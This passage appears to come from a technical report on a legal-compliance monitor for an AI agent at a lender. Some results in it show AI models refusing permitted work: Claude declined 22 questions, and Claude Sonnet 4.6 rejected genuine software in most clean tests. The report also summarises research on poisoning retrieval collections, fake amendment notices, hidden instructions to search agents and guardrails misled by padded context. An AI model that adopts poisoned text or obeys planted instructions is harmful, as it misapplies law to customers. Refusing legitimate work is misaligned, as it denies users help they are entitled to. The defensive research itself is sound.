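| Claude Sonnet 3.7, version applied | 5 | 56 | 70 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning | 0 | 17 | 51 | 50 |

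Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so getting 40% of outcomes right from memory may be no better than guessing. Even with dated statutes, only about half the answers had entirely correct reasoning. The reasoning matters because a monitor will reuse it as a rule, and a rule based on a lucky answer can fail in the next case.

When the prompt contained no legal texts, GPT-5.1 never declined to answer, while Claude declined 22 times. The prompt may have caused some of these refusals, because it still told the models to rely only on the legal texts it contained. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored the answers, and a legal expert who rescored 192 answers from the whole benchmark mostly agreed with it. Newer models will know about the 2025 tenancy change, but they will have the same problem with amendments made after their training.

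### How a date filter works

The version of the system that searches by meaning works as follows:

1. A program finds the as-of date in the question by matching the pattern of a date.
2. It excludes every version of every section that wasn't valid on that date.
3. The language model names the statute that applies.
4. The program compares the question with the remaining pieces of that statute and picks the six closest.
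5. It fetches the full sections that contain those pieces.
6. The model answers from the full sections.

The alternative version changes only the search, by having the model pick sections from the statute's table of contents. The two versions did about equally well, which suggests that the date filter mattered more than the search method.

Suppose each version of a section has a start date s and an end date e, which is the first day on which it no longer applies. The filter keeps the version for an as-of date d only if

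s ≤ d < e

In the tenant's case, the old version ends on 1 January 2025 and the new one starts the same day, so for 20 February 2025 the program keeps only the new one. A search by meaning alone can't make this choice reliably, because it treats two versions that differ in a single word as almost identical. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of the questions, accuracy fell substantially.

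The filter depends on correct dates in the collection. If someone entered 9 July 2024 as the start date of the anti-money-laundering regulation, the filter would wrongly keep it for a deletion in December 2026. For a rule about conduct, the start date s should be the date of application.

Reliable dates are also hard to obtain for German law. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of earlier consolidated statutes (texts that incorporate all amendments up to a given day), so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website. EUR-Lex makes this easier for EU law by including the date in each consolidated version's identifier. For example, the identifier for the AI Act as amended in July 2026 ends in 20260727.

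Fan, Zhou and colleagues built a similar filter for 16 Chinese statutes and trained a search agent to use it (*Can LLMs Time Travel?*, 2026). One test question concerned an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004, in which an audio recording contradicted a notarised will. The notarised will prevailed under the old Inheritance Law, but the 2021 Civil Code no longer gives notarised wills priority. Their agent found the old law and answered correctly, while the systems they compared it with applied the Code and reached the opposite result. Agents without this training rarely put a date in their search queries.

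### Web search and older law

The other 197 Munich questions test the opposite mistake, applying today's law to an old case. In one, a police officer orders a blood test from a drunk driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful, but the law changed that August and now allows it. These are the percentages of correct outcomes for the 113 questions that depend on a single section:

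| Model | Memory | Web search | Dated statutes, search by meaning | Dated statutes, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |

Web search helped Claude a lot but did not help GPT-5.2. The researchers then split the questions about older law at 30 October 2014. With web search, scores were 0.20 to 0.24 points higher on a 0-to-1 scale for cases after that date than for earlier ones. In the other settings, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and so return the current statute even when the question is about the past. They call the evidence for such a bias in the models themselves mixed.

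A preference for recent law can cause errors even when the monitor is checking a deletion today, because it also favours laws that are too new to apply, such as the anti-money-laundering regulation, on which law firms have been publishing articles since 2024. A lender also needs older law for some of its work, such as handling a complaint about a fee it charged in 2019.

### Choosing the date

Each Munich question contains the date that a date filter needs, but a real file may contain several dates. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, give the example of a court that ruled in 2023 on a guarantee from 2016. Between those dates, in 2021, China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes. The law in force at the time of the decisive event normally governs, but there are exceptions, such as when the newer law fills a gap or protects the parties better.

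The researchers collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code, and tested nine models on samples from both halves. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that applied. Each model's score was the number of provisions that both it and the court cited, in the same version, divided by the number that either cited. Every model scored above 70% on cases under the Code and below 25% on cases under the old statutes. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from citing the Code where an older statute governed.

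In separate multiple-choice tests, the models attributed at least 88% of provisions to the right statute and answered more than 80% of questions about retroactivity correctly, so this result reflects a failure to apply the rules to the cases rather than a lack of legal knowledge. A short reminder to consider the timing of events and retroactivity raised GPT-5.4's score on old-law cases from 24% to 42% at its highest reasoning setting, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from under 15% to nearly 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from below 3% to only 10% to 13%.

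A developer can easily add such a reminder to a monitor's prompt, but judging by these figures, the monitor would still get most old-law cases wrong. Huang and colleagues point out that date-filtered retrieval can't solve the problem alone, because somebody first has to decide which event counts. For the 2019 fee, the monitor can treat the date like an uncertain connecting fact and run the filter for the dates of the contract, the charge and the complaint. If the verdicts differ, it needs to retrieve the transitional provisions and refer the question of which date governs to a lawyer.

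### Gaps in the amendment record

To keep a rulebook current, a monitor needs a record of which text replaced which, but such records are seldom complete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) found that language models often fail to notice a missing entry even when given both the old and the new text.

Researchers took 48 technical standards for the internet that newer standards had replaced, and for each wrote an answer that wrongly cited the old one. Four models checked the answers. Each model received the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, without any sentence that stated the replacement. In some runs it also received a line from an amendment record about the cited standard. The researchers counted an error as caught only if the model gave replacement as the reason.

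With a correct record, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. A simple lookup program would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as in force. These are the numbers of errors that each model caught among those 24:

| Model | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record presented as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
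|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the faulty record than with no record. In most of the cases they missed, they raised no objection of any kind. The wording "no replacement recorded" was literally true but helped little. The pattern held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the entries, although the two halves overlapped.

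A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches for three models, but also their false positives. The test included 48 correct answers that cited a standard which a newer one had supplemented but not replaced. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of these from the texts alone, none with the faulty record, and eight again with the warning. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing them against each other. A further run gave the models the option to report that the record and the texts disagreed. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, the others for at most three. This option is easy to add, so a monitor's output format should include it.

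This check is probably harder for law than for these internet standards. In 33 of the 48 pairs, the old and new standards had nearly the same title. Where the title had changed, Gemma caught only two of 15 errors from the texts alone, and Claude caught seven. When the EU regulation replaces national rules in July 2027, it will differ from them in title, structure and often language. The test also covered only cases where a whole document was replaced, while most amending acts change a few sections.

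Many amending acts list only the changes, such as a new wording for one sentence, so somebody has to merge them into the old text. Shah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models merged 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments without error. A monitor should therefore use a consolidated text from a publisher that maintains one, and check the official journal for amendments the publisher hasn't yet included.

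### Accurate quotation of the wrong law

An answer can match its retrieved text word for word and still misstate the law. De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, gives the example of a user asking whether Brazil's constitution contained a right to housing in 1999. Article 6 lists this right today, so a system with only the current text would answer yes and quote the article accurately. The correct answer is no, because an amendment added the right in 2000. A program like the one Das and colleagues used, which checks claims against retrieved passages, would normally accept the wrong answer.

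A date filter can find the text in force on a given date, but courts can change what a provision means without changing its wording. The presumption of innocence in Brazil's constitution has been worded the same way since 1988. In 1991 the country's highest court allowed prison sentences to begin after a failed first appeal. In 2009 it required a final judgment, in 2016 it returned to the earlier view, and in 2019 it required a final judgment again. A dated collection would hold identical text for all of these periods. De Martim proposes storing binding decisions as dated events alongside amendments, so that a search returns both the text and the interpretation that applied on a given date.

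The article is theoretical and includes no experiment. The Munich results support its claim about dates, but nobody seems to have measured how often a changed interpretation misleads a retrieval system. The lender's monitor can at least search for court decisions on each section it adopts and, when it can't access case law, mark the rule as unchecked for changes in interpretation.

### What each rule should carry

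A provisional rule should carry enough information for a program to decide whether to use it on a given day, and for a person to check that decision. For the lender's retention rule, the record might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Instrument | German Money Laundering Act, section 8, from the justice ministry's website |
| Version | The exact wording, with the name and date of the act that last amended the section |
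| Applies from | The date on which this wording began to apply |
| Applies until | Open, with a review before 10 July 2027 |
| Transitional conditions | Any facts that change the date, such as when the business relationship began |
| Interpretation | Court decisions found, or "not searched" |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026, with the sources consulted |
| New check due | On any of the events below, and in any case after a fixed period |

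A new check is necessary when:

- an official journal publishes an act that amends or repeals the instrument, or the EU law behind it;
- a date of application or the end of a transitional period approaches;
- a court changes the interpretation of the provision;
- a case has an as-of date outside the period for which the monitor has confirmed the wording.

News articles and newsletters can prompt a check, but the monitor should confirm any reported amendment in the official journal, because the report may be premature or fabricated.

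Checks at fixed intervals are still necessary, because the monitor may miss such an event. Suppose the rulebook has n rules and each changes on average λ times a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has changed after t years is

1 − e^(−nλt)

With 20 rules that each change once every five years on average, n is 20 and λ is 0.2.

| Time since the last check | Chance that at least one rule has changed |
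|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 7 days | 7% |
| 30 days | 28% |
| 90 days | 63% |

If all 20 rules came from one statute and always changed together, the chance of a change within 90 days would be only about 5%, but a change would affect the whole rulebook. The rate of change is an assumption, and a lender could replace it with the rate at which its statutes were actually amended in recent years.

Even weekly checks can be too slow. The EU published the AI Act amendment on a Friday, and it entered into force the following Monday. Looking up a date in an official database takes little time, so the monitor can do it every day and reread the text only when something has changed. Professional guidelines need a fixed expiry date more than statutes do, because they can go out of date without anyone formally withdrawing them, as clinical guidelines often do.

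When a check is overdue, the monitor should keep the rule. If the justice ministry's website is down on the day the customer in Munich asks for erasure, the monitor can still hold the deletion, because the lender normally has a month to respond and a deletion can't be undone. It should mark the retention rule as overdue for a check and tell the lender when it last confirmed the wording.

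## Keeping false or distracting text out of the rulebook

A date filter can't detect a fabricated law or amendment, because the writer can give it any date. In an ordinary question-and-answer service, a false page misleads the person who asked, but if a monitor adopts the page as a rule, the error affects every later case until somebody notices. Anyone who can place a page where the monitor searches can therefore loosen or tighten what it enforces.

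Suppose the lender's monitor estimates a 0.95 chance that deleting the Munich customer's identification records would break the law, and blocks the deletion. A false notice of a new exemption for small lenders could lower that estimate to 0.01, and the monitor would then allow the deletion. The true chance is still 0.95, so under the losses assumed earlier, the expected loss rises from 0.5 to 95. A false text that tightens a rule also does harm, because the lender would refuse lawful requests. But the lender is more likely to hear about that error, since customers complain about refusals and rarely about deletions they asked for.

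### False documents among building regulations

The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) is the closest test to the monitor's situation. It measures what happens when somebody adds false documents to a collection of official UK guidance on building regulations. The experiments used LightRAG, an open-source question-answering system, with a DeepSeek model. Like most retrieval systems, LightRAG cuts documents into passages. It also uses a language model to extract facts from the passages and merge them into a graph, with short descriptions of each item and how it relates to others. When a user asks a question, the system can put both passages and graph descriptions into the prompt.

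The researcher wrote 150 questions, mostly about numbers such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and asked each one three times. A false document counted as successful only if at least two of the three answers contained the false value, left out the correct one and were not refusals. With five false passages per question, the system returned the false value for 33 of the 150 questions, or 22%. Counted by individual answers, a single false passage succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 24% for five.

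The correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers in the five-passage test, although the false passages had not pushed the correct ones out of the prompt. False values that loosened a requirement succeeded exactly as often as those that tightened it. Accuracy among answered questions fell from 90% to 68%, but the share of answers in firm language such as "must" fell only from 63% to 59%, so the wording gave readers little warning of the errors.

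A smaller test used three invented amendment notices, one of which lowered the required height of guarding at roof edges from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. The researcher asked about each notice three times in each of two collections. All 18 answers repeated the false value and presented it as the result of a 2026 amendment. The automatic scoring still marked 10 of them as fully correct because they mentioned the genuine value, though only as the old rule. A monitor's developer who tests only whether the right number appears would miss this failure.

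### Low attack rates and refusals

The thesis also tested three defences. The first is an approved list containing each official document's name and hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters the text. The system ranks passages from unlisted documents so low that they drop out of the prompt. The second, a graph check, removes relations that contradict a table of correct values. The third, an answer check, uses another model to compare each sentence with the evidence it cites, and withholds the answer unless the evidence confirms it.

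These tests used a different set of false documents from the one that produced the 33 false values. The set used here targeted the graph and had succeeded for 22 of the 150 questions. The table covers 72 questions with false documents and 78 without, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

| Defence | False value returned | Refused | Correct, with false documents | Correct, without false documents |
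|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved list | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Approved list and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

The last row has the best attack rate in the second column, but an attack rate means little without the refusal rate and the accuracy on ordinary questions. A refusal counts as a failed attack, so a system that refused every question would have a perfect score. All four combinations that included the answer check refused 69% to 80% of the questions with false documents and lost 58 to 74 points of accuracy on ordinary questions.

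In the main run, the answer check only flagged sentences it couldn't confirm and never identified a contradiction. The set-up was partly at fault, because LightRAG cites whole files and the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages. Checking against the exact passage might work better. The check we tested withheld 73% of answers to the questions without false documents. At that rate, a monitor that looked up 1,000 rules a day would send the lender's compliance team about 730 needless queries.

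The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half the questions, and a table of correct numbers can't expose a false claim about when a rule applies.

The approved list worked by excluding documents based on their source, without judging their content. In a separate test on a collection with no false documents, it did not measurably reduce accuracy. That result only just met the margin set in advance, and a variant that used a different part of the graph to compare search results lost 32 points.

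### Unlisted text in the graph

An approved list could also exclude a genuine amendment that nobody has added yet. To test this, He wrote 20 questions that depended on a real 2026 amendment. The system answered 3 of them correctly without the amendment in the collection, 16 with it in the collection and on the list, and 17 with it in the collection but not on the list. In that last case, the filter should have kept the text out.

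The filter had excluded every passage of the unlisted amendment. But LightRAG had already extracted facts from the amendment when it built the graph, and the graph descriptions don't record which document they came from. The researcher could trace the amendment's distinctive wording for 16 questions, and in 14 of them the amendment reached the model through the graph. False text could reach the model the same way. In the few answers where a false value got past the approved list, the system had cited no false passage. The researcher examined the full prompts for two of these questions and found the false claim in the graph descriptions every time.

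The organisation therefore has to enforce the list before the system indexes anything. This would also remove the accidental benefit for genuine amendments, because an unlisted amendment would be absent from the index. The system would then probably do about as badly as it did without the amendment, when it answered 3 of 20 questions. The main drawback of an approved list is the delay until somebody approves a new law.

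These results come from one system, one model and a main collection of only two large documents. The size of the effects could be different in a German banking collection. The leak through the graph results from the system's design, so it could occur in any system that extracts facts from documents before filtering them.

### Search agents and unreliable pages

A monitor that searches the open web has no approved list of sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested how often LLM search agents endorse false claims in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* They gave 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced up to three of the ten search results with false pages promoting a product or service. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended that product or service. Success rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini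 3 Flash and depended heavily on the kind of page.

| False content in the search results | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the agent | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that looked like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
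| An institutional-looking page and others citing it | 37.2% | 65.9% |

The models were good at ignoring commands but much worse at recognising false evidence. In a further test on Gemini 3 Flash, false evidence succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three that appeared independent. Repeating the same source or changing its position in the results made almost no difference.

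A model can also be too distrustful. When asked about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the genuine software in 8 of 10 tests that contained no false pages. GPT-5.4-mini never rejected it in those tests, but it recommended an invented add-on in all 10 tests with false pages. A monitor with similar weaknesses might reject a genuine statute because it was new and unfamiliar, or adopt an invented one.

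These were recommendations of products and services, and the researchers made sure the false pages appeared in the results. So the percentages don't measure how often a monitor would adopt a false law in practice.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, tested models on four fictional worlds so that they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The worlds comprised 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, and the models answered 587 questions about them. In half the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%. The models could search as often as they liked, and the other articles contained the truth, but GPT-5 hardly searched more than it did without the false article. It averaged about 6.6 searches and page reads per question, up from 6.5, and its stated confidence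 stayed high.

In a small sample from one of these worlds, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. This suggests the evidence was enough for a careful reader. All six models tested are more than a year old, and current ones may do better.

The false article had a much larger effect than a single institutional-looking page had in Chen and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that the models had no knowledge of the invented worlds and couldn't detect odd claims about them. A monitor's model will probably have good knowledge of Article 17 of the GDPR but may have little of a minor German retention duty, which would make a false page about that duty harder to detect.

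### Verdicts that change when somebody adds harmless text

Genuine text can also mislead a guardrail. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, first alone and then together with five harmless Wikipedia passages. A guardrail should give the same verdict both times. On average, 10.9% of verdicts changed, with a range from 3% to 24%. When the guardrails judged a model's answer instead of a request, 8.4% of verdicts changed.

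Most of the changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, with a rate of 72% for requests and 64% in a sample of 150 changes for answers. One passage was enough to cause many of the changes, and further passages added few. Randomly chosen passages had a similar but often somewhat weaker effect.

The researchers also tested 1,569 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. About 14% of verdicts changed, but this time two-thirds of the changes were corrections. The passages seem to push guardrails towards a "safe" verdict, which helps with harmless requests but makes them miss harmful ones.

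Neither of two simple remedies solved the problem. In the one model tested, more reasoning reduced the rate of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points for requests and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guardrails to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts in most tests, but for four of the five guardrails that judged requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors.

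Long texts have a similar effect. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short harmful texts in neutral Wikipedia text and tested 15 guardrail configurations. Average detection fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. When the researchers filled the same length with copies of the harmful text, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. Detection fell least for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, from 84% to 69%. Splitting the text and checking each piece improved the average result of six guardrails by 22%.

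Both studies tested general safety judgments with irrelevant text, while a monitor needs the rules in its prompt. The results are still a reason to leave out every passage that doesn't bear on the action. A monitor that reviews a long log should also divide the log into pieces, but keep each rule together with its exceptions.

### Defences in order

The defences start with where the monitor searches and end with who approves the result.

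| Defence | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Search only official domains | No direct test; asking a model to prefer trusted sites had little effect |
| 2. Check signatures and hashes | Hashes tested as part of the approved list; no test of signatures on legal texts |
| 3. Enforce an approved list before indexing | Tested only as a filter after indexing |
| 4. Confirm any claimed amendment in a second source | No direct test |
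| 5. Treat retrieved text as data | Defensive prompts tested, with partial success |
| 6. Require a person to approve changes that loosen a rule | No direct test |

A program should enforce the list of official domains by comparing web addresses, because a model can be fooled by a page that only looks official. The lender's list might contain EUR-Lex, the German justice ministry's site and BaFin's. Chen and colleagues assumed that attackers did not control real government sites, so such a list should have excluded the false pages in their test. The list would still let in some text that isn't law, since official sites also publish drafts and consultation responses.

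A digital signature shows who issued a file and whether anybody has altered it since. *CheckLex*, from the Publications Office of the EU, lets anyone upload a file from the Official Journal and verify its signature. According to the office's *Legal notice*, only the electronic edition of the journal has counted as authentic EU legislation since 1 July 2013. The consolidated texts on EUR-Lex are not part of the journal, so a monitor that works from them should compare important wording with the signed acts.

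The monitor also has to verify the file before extracting its text. The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) signs official PDFs but warns that the signature doesn't transfer to copied text. After extraction, the monitor can store a hash of the text to detect later changes. Regulators' guidance may be unsigned, although GPO's *digital content solutions* describes an automated service for signing federal agencies' PDFs.

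Even a valid signature doesn't guarantee that a search will return the right passage. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) studied signed packages that contain both text and the numerical representations used to search it. If somebody tampers with the representations before the package is signed, the search can return the wrong passage even though the text and signature are valid. In one test, a check that tolerated small numerical differences let tampered representations through, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. The lender can avoid this by computing the representations itself from text it has verified.

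For the approved list, He recommends that organisations treat permission to add documents as a privileged role and log every addition. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping provenance at every stage from intake to answer. LightRAG's graph descriptions did not do this. Removing the graph would close that route but not stop false passages. In the thesis's test of LightRAG with passage search alone, false documents still reduced accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%.

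Checking the official journal for a reported amendment also protects against invented amendments. Another web page is weak confirmation, because Gemini 3 Flash treated a false claim as true more often with each added source that appeared independent. If the monitor can't find the amending act in Germany's Federal Law Gazette, it should keep the existing rule and report the discrepancy.

Treating retrieved text as data means that the monitor never follows instructions found in a page. The model that reads a page should only fill in fields such as the duty, the exception and the date, and should not be able to change settings or approve actions. This protects against hidden instructions, which models already resisted well in Chen and colleagues' test, but it doesn't keep a false exemption out of the rules. The researchers also tried a prompt that told agents to examine sources, compare claims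 and watch for injected instructions. The prompt reduced successful attacks from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

For the last defence, a change counts as loosening the rulebook if it would permit any action that the rulebook doesn't permit now. This covers new exceptions, higher thresholds and repeals. It also covers a change from "keep for at least five years" to "delete after three", which sounds stricter but permits a deletion in the fourth year.

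Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe a similar safeguard, in which one key is enough to add text but changing existing text requires signatures from several editors. Their checks rejected all 12 structurally tampered updates they tested. A lender would need a stricter safeguard, because a new document can also loosen a rule by creating an exemption. The person who approves the change should see the signed original beside the old rule, not only the model's summary, since false answers in the building-regulations test were about as firmly worded as correct ones.

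The monitor can provisionally apply a change that only tightens a rule, but it should tell the lender, because false text can tighten rules too. Approval needn't take much time, since with 20 rules and the rate of change assumed earlier, the lender would review about four genuine changes a year.

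## Turning regulatory text into rules a monitor can check

The monitor can't yet tell whether a deletion is allowed, even if its copy of the German Money Laundering Act is genuine and current. Section 8 of the Act concerns records, business relationships and calendar years, while the agent issues commands such as "delete customer 4417". A checkable rule has to connect the Act's terms to the command through facts the monitor can look up.

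### One clause converted by hand

Section 8 requires banks and some other businesses to keep the records they make when they identify a customer. They must keep these records for five years, or longer if another law requires it, and destroy them after ten years at the latest. For a customer with an account, the retention period starts at the end of the calendar year in which the business relationship ends.

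| Part of the rule | In section 8 | Fact the monitor looks up |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Businesses that the Act covers, including banks | The lender's banking licence |
| Condition | The record comes from identifying a customer, and the period hasn't ended | The record's type and the date the relationship ended |
| Duty | Keep the record | Whether the agent's command would delete it |
| Exception | A longer period under another law | Whether another retention rule covers the record |
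| Upper limit | Destroy the record after ten years | The date the relationship ended |

Let d be the as-of date and y the year in which the relationship ended. The monitor blocks the deletion of an identification record if the relationship is still open or if

d ≤ 31 December of the year y + 5

If the customer in Munich closed his account on 12 March 2023, the lender has to keep the copy of his passport until the end of 2028. The rule doesn't stop the agent from deleting his newsletter preferences, because they aren't identification records. If the agent's only command deletes the whole file, the monitor has to block it and suggest deleting the records separately. If the file has no end date, the monitor should ask for it.

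A longer retention period under another law can be a separate rule, because the monitor blocks a deletion whenever any rule forbids it. An exception that lifts a duty has to stay in the same rule as the duty, or the monitor will enforce the duty in cases where it doesn't apply.

The lender needs a different mechanism for the duty to destroy the records after ten years: a scheduled task that lists the records due for destruction. *What Can Be Enforced?* proves that a guardrail which only allows or blocks actions can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". It can't recall a payment that has gone out, and if it blocks payments to be safe, it also stops ones that somebody would have confirmed. With reliable facts, such a guardrail can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access.

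### Words without an observable test

Article 17 of the GDPR is harder to convert. Its exception for legal duties covers data only as far as processing is "necessary" to comply. The retention rule settles whether this covers the passport copy, but two lawyers could disagree about an employee's note of a phone call about the passport. Article 17 also requires a company that has made data public to take "reasonable steps" to tell other companies about an erasure request, considering the available technology and the cost. The lender's database has no field that shows whether the steps taken were reasonable.

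One option is to replace the vague term with something a program can check. Hong and colleagues discuss an airline's rule that its agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. A program could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". That is easy to check, but it would also block compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

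An airline can change its own policy in this way, but a bank can't change Article 17, so any replacement wording is only an approximation, and a court will still apply the original. The rulebook should keep the original wording beside the approximation and send doubtful cases to a person. Some vague terms come with a specific limit that covers part of the requirement. For example, a program can check whether the bank met the GDPR's usual one-month deadline for erasure requests, but not whether it answered "without undue delay", as the law also requires.

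### How ShieldAgent builds its rules

Chen, Kang and Li (2025) automated the conversion in *ShieldAgent*, a guardrail that checks the actions of other agents. Its sources are government regulations such as the EU's AI Act, company handbooks and constraints that users provide. It builds a rulebook from them in six steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, extracts each policy together with the definitions of its terms, its scope and a reference to the source.
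2. The model translates each policy into rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events.
3. It corrects rules that don't match the source, splits compound rules and replaces vague conditions with observable ones.
4. It merges rules and conditions that repeat each other, then returns to step 3 until nothing changes or the budget runs out.
5. A program groups the rules by the action they concern, so that a deletion triggers only the rules relevant to deletions.
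6. Training gives each rule a weight.

Poly-Guard's developers also split and merged rules, but left them in ordinary language. In ShieldAgent, a rule consists of predicates, which are statements that are true or false at a given moment. An action predicate describes what the agent is about to do, and a state predicate describes the situation. One rule from the handbook of GitLab, a software company, is:

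(is_confidential_data AND NOT user_authorized) IMPLIES NOT delete_data

Temporal logic adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until", which allow rules about the order of events. Other rules don't restrict actions but connect facts. For example, data that contain private information count as "red data" under GitLab's policy. If the monitor misjudges one fact, such a rule can help to correct it. The lender's rule would be:

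always ((identification_record AND retention_period_running) IMPLIES NOT delete_record)

The system estimates how vague each rule is to decide which to refine first. It averages each predicate's similarity to the closest few of its kind, assuming that a concrete predicate differs clearly from the rest. A rule is as vague as its vaguest predicate. The assumption could fail for statutes, where a five-year duty for one kind of record and an eight-year duty for another are both precise but worded almost alike. A model that merged them would remove a real duty. The developers suggest that human experts review the final rules and correct them where necessary.

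When the protected agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that action and plans how to establish each fact they depend on. It can search the history of the run, ask a small model a yes-or-no question or call a content-moderation service. A program then checks each rule against these facts. ShieldAgent outputs a verdict, any violated rules and an explanation.

### Weighing rules against each other

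ShieldAgent's verdict depends on the rules' weights. Let W₁ be the total weight of the rules that are satisfied if the agent acts, and W₀ the total for the rules that are satisfied if it doesn't. The system compares two probabilities:

P(act) = e^W₁ / (e^W₁ + e^W₀)

P(not act) = e^W₀ / (e^W₁ + e^W₀)

The action counts as safe only if

P(act) − P(not act) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold that the user sets, with higher values for more critical uses.

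Suppose deleting the customer's records satisfies only a rule about carrying out customers' requests, with a weight of 0.5. Not deleting them satisfies only the retention rule, with a weight of 2. Then

P(act) = e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^2) = 1.65 / (1.65 + 7.39) ≈ 0.18

and P(not act) is about 0.82. The difference is −0.64, so at a threshold of 0 the deletion is unsafe.

Weights can also produce a legally wrong verdict. If three rules with a weight of 0.8 each favoured the deletion, W₁ would be 2.4. The probabilities would be 0.60 and 0.40, and the deletion would count as safe although it still breaks the retention duty. Chen, Kang and Li chose weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute can cause many false positives. That is a good reason to give unreviewed rules low weights, but once a lawyer has confirmed a binding duty, the monitor should treat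 it as absolute, however many other rules favour the action.

### What the ShieldAgent test measured

The researchers built a test from 3,110 recorded runs of web agents in six environments, including an online shop, GitLab and a customer-management system. Half the runs complied with every policy. In the other half, the agent broke at least one rule because the researchers had tampered with its memory or manipulated the web pages it saw. All the guardrails in the table used GPT-4o and received the same policies. The figures are averages over the two kinds of attack.

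| Guardrail | Violated rules found | False positive rate | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in its prompt | 31.5% | 7.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o checking one rule at a time | 72.0% | 16.6% | 78 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier guardrail | 63.0% | 12.5% | 61 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.1% | 4.8% | 32 |

Checking the rules one at a time found more than twice as many violations as a single prompt, but it also raised many more false alarms. ShieldAgent found more violations than the one-by-one check, raised fewer false alarms, and took less than half as long.

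The researchers supplied the policy documents, so ShieldAgent didn't have to search for them, decide which country's rules applied or check that they were current. The 90.1% figure also doesn't measure how well it extracted the rules, because the attacks were designed to break rules it had already extracted. The test would seldom have included a rule it had missed.

Half the test runs were violations, a much higher share than a bank would expect in practice. Suppose the lender's agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them break a rule. At the same false positive rate as in the test, ShieldAgent would wrongly flag about 480 permitted actions.

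In a further experiment, ShieldAgent checked an agent step by step and gave it feedback. The share of successfully completed GitLab tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 22.8% to 50.7%. This was the largest improvement in any of the six environments, but the agent still broke a policy in nearly half the completed tasks.

### Rules with a link to their source

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), at the data-storage company Pure Storage, kept the rules in ordinary language. Their *Policy-as-Prompt* describes a system that reads a company's design documents and code and picks out the sentences that limit what an agent may receive or produce. Another model checks each choice. The system then arranges the rules in a tree, with links to their sources and examples from the documents. It uses the tree to write two prompts, one for a model that checks the agent's inputs and one for a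 model that checks its outputs. Security engineers can approve the prompts, ask for changes or reject them.

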